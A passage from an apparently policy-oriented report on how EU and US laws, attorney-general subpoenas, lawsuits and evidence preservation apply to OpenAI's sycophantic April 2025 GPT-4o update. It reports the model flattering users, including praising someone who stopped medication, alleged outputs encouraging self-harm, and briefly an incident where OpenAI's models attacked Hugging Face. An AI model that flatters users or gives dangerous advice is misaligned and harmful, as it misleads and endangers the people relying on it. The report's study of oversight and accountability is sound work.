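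"Additional information" could include every reward weight or the testers' Slack messages, so this power covers much more than the form does. But the Commission can use it only to check compliance with the Act. If a developer had no duty to assess sycophancy, it could argue that its testers' complaints about flattery were irrelevant. The dispute over systemic risk therefore affects which records the Commission can demand, as well as which ones a developer must create.

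The AI Office can evaluate a model directly when documents aren't enough or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The experts could test a current model for sycophancy without relying on the company's scores, but they could test a withdrawn version like HH only if the company had kept a copy.

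The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when those fall short. Informal talks may get answers faster than a legal demand, but outsiders may never learn what the company said.

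The European Commission also takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This channel would have done little about HH, because OpenAI launched HH only in ChatGPT and the channel is not meant for the ordinary users who noticed the flattery.

### American laws on frontier models

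California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so the law might not have covered that model.

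A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a flattering model persuaded 60 people in separate conversations to stop taking their medication, the resulting injuries would probably not count as a single incident, and the model would have done none of the listed things.

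The table compares what the EU rules and SB 53 would require for each of the four records.

| Record | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mixture | A general description of what the model is designed to optimise for | Nothing specific |
| Change log | Updated documentation, with earlier versions kept | A public report on a new or substantially modified frontier model |
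| Test results | Evaluation results, with most detail on systemic risks | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Launch sign-off | Key decisions in assessing systemic risks | A description of how catastrophic-risk reviews affect decisions to deploy |

SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a safety document it publishes to keep the unredacted information for five years. That would preserve the full safety report, but not the training logs or messages behind it.

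New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar focus on catastrophic harm. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. An audit could give an outsider access to a company's files every year, which no disclosure rule does. But an auditor checking protections against catastrophic harm would have little reason to ask why a chatbot had become more flattering, and an annual audit might come long after a failed update.

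A repeat of the April update would therefore probably not trigger any duty under the three state laws. In the EU, the developer might have to update its documentation, and would have to report the update if it seriously harmed someone. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to record the weight of each reward signal or a tester's objection to the model's tone, so those records would exist only if the developer had made them for its own purposes.

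### The attorneys general's letter and subpoena

State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly than legislators have. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, publish timelines for detecting and responding to them, and let outside evaluators publish without the company's approval. Lyn (2026) quotes their warning that developers "may be held accountable for the outputs of their GenAI products".

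If OpenAI had followed these requests in April 2025, it would have had a sycophancy test result for HH and probably a written plan for withdrawing the model. The requests would have produced less evidence about the reward mixture, since a company can test a model for sycophancy without recording which signal caused it. The letter had no legal force of its own. Its main legal effect may come later, because a company that ignored it would find it hard to claim it had not been warned of the risk.

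On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general, led by New York's. Unlike the letter, it was a legal demand for documents. The Wall Street Journal saw the subpoena and reported that it covered subjects including user engagement and retention, deep learning models, model sycophancy and company policies. Reuters confirmed several of these subjects through its own source. The version of its report in the Miami Herald, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, lists retention, deep learning models and internal policies but not sycophancy. The public evidence that the subpoena covers sycophancy therefore comes mainly from the Journal.

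These subjects closely match the missing records from April 2025. Documents on user retention might show whether managers launched HH because people returned to it more often. Documents on sycophancy could include the testers' Slack channel. "Deep learning models" is broad enough to include reward settings, and "company policies" might include the rules for approving a launch. How much OpenAI must produce will depend on the subpoena's wording, the dates it covers and any negotiations between the lawyers.

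Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) describes the investigation as an information-gathering exercise, and the subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously. It also said it already had measures in place to protect its customers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

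A subpoena for documents generally can't make a company create new ones. If OpenAI never ran an ablation without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the attorneys general can't obtain its results, but they can obtain whatever OpenAI wrote about the decision not to run one, or learn that it wrote nothing.

### The state and private lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the state accuses them of knowingly releasing an unsafe product, hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. On the claim about suppressed warnings, OpenAI's launch records could help Florida if they contain a clear warning about HH and a reply that the schedule mattered more, or help OpenAI if they contain a dated note showing that managers checked the warning and found little wrong. However, the warnings Florida has in mind may not concern HH, and its accusations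 remain unproven.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in mid-October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, and that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others.

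Some of these alleged harms resemble the replies that made HH notorious, such as its praise for someone who had stopped taking medication. But the resemblance doesn't show that HH caused any of the injuries in the suits. A state could also win without proving which training change made the model flattering. Consumer protection law mostly concerns whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, so a court may care more about what OpenAI knew and told users than about how it weighted two reward signals.

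A state's case could depend on the dates in the records. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI's release notes described "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded. A state could argue that this description was misleading if the files showed that managers already knew of severe flattery. If the first clear complaint came the next day, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI had hidden the problem at launch.

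Private plaintiffs usually have to connect the product to a particular injury. In California, one judge handles the shared pretrial work in a group of coordinated injury cases against OpenAI, which should reduce duplicate demands for training files and the risk of conflicting orders. But each plaintiff has a different history with the chatbot, and the version one plaintiff used may be irrelevant to another's case.

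In the best-known private case, the parents of a 16-year-old who died on 11 April 2025 sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. He died two weeks before the company finished releasing HH, so the records of earlier versions matter most in that case. Evidence about HH might show how OpenAI made launch decisions in general, but HH's reward weights couldn't explain an earlier model's replies.

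A plaintiff who used ChatGPT in late April could still face the difficulty in Ana's case. Even if the serving log showed that HH had produced a harmful reply, OpenAI could argue that GG might have produced the same reply.

### Preserving the evidence about GPT-4o

In the United States, a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Before then, it doesn't have to keep everything unless another law or an agreement requires it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to preserve some records for a period after the April failure, because the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's death came four months later.

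For example, if OpenAI normally deleted its serving logs after 90 days, the logs from 25 April would have been deleted on 24 July, about a month before that suit. OpenAI might have expected litigation sooner, given the public reaction to HH, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a judge of that. Once that suit was filed, OpenAI would have found it hard to claim that records of GPT-4o's training and testing were irrelevant.

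An attorney general can make the duty more explicit by sending a preservation demand. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent one on 3 August 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They listed 11 groups of material, including internal investigations, safety policies for evaluations, and any concerns or complaints about safeguards in testing. They warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions if litigation followed. Six of the 15 signatory states were among the eight named in the October suits.

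That demand concerned a different incident. A similar demand for April 2025 would need to cover the HH and GG models and the rejected candidates, along with their reward models, training settings, test outputs, serving logs and Slack messages. It would have to name the saved models explicitly, because a lawyer who thinks of evidence as documents and emails might not realise that a model is evidence too.

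OpenAI may still have GPT-4o even though it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Storing a model costs little compared with serving it to users. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters would need 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. To run the model years later, the company would also need to keep compatible software.

User conversations are harder to preserve fairly. In May 2025, a federal judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep new logs ended in September. The order may have saved some conversations from the weeks around the rollback, but it was meant to preserve evidence for the copyright case and did not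 require OpenAI to keep HH's weights or the testers' notes.

The privacy objection is much weaker for reward settings, test scores and approvals, because those records needn't contain any user's conversations. A narrow order could preserve them with little loss of privacy. It could require OpenAI to keep full conversations only for people who had sued or agreed to take part, and less revealing data, such as model versions and times, for everyone else.

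A court can impose sanctions on a party that loses evidence it should have kept. In federal court, the penalty for losing electronic records depends partly on intent. If the loss was careless, the judge can try to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A penalty can't show how much weight HH's training gave to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

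### What lawsuits add, and where they stop

Litigation can produce evidence that a voluntary audit might miss. Each side can demand emails and messages, ask for written answers, and question witnesses under oath. A lawyer could ask Turley which A/B result persuaded him to support the launch, then show him a message he sent that morning. Witnesses who lie risk a perjury charge, a more serious penalty than the job loss an employee might face for misleading an auditor. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look for records the company would prefer to leave out.

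The evidence arrives late, though. By November 2026, the April update was 19 months old, and a trial could still be far off. An engineer who knew in 2025 why someone had raised a reward weight may no longer work at OpenAI. An auditor with access before launch could have asked about the weight while OpenAI still had time to change it.

The records that a lawsuit can obtain also depend on the injuries that people allege. A judge may allow questions about whether OpenAI ignored warnings of self-harm but refuse a demand for every experiment with memory or fresher data. The court could then have good evidence about the launch decision but too little to explain the training failure. The evidence would also leave out people who received bad advice but never sued.

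Legal privilege can keep some evidence out of discovery. If engineers investigated the flattery as part of their ordinary work, the plaintiffs could probably obtain most of what they wrote. If OpenAI's lawyers directed the investigation after the first lawsuit, the engineers' analysis could be privileged, although the underlying facts would not be. The plaintiffs might therefore be unable to see the most thorough explanation of HH.

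Any records the plaintiffs obtain may never become public. Courts often let companies mark training methods as trade secrets and require the other side to keep them confidential. A settlement can then end the case without a trial or a finding about what happened. Researchers and other developers might still have only OpenAI's postmortem, even if the lawyers had learned why HH became so flattering.

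A settlement can also create duties that no statute contains. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case with Facebook and required independent audits every two years for 20 years. The state attorneys general could seek similar terms from OpenAI, such as a sycophancy test and a written reply to testers' objections before each ChatGPT update. They would also need to check the resulting records closely. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order even though the audits were in place, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.
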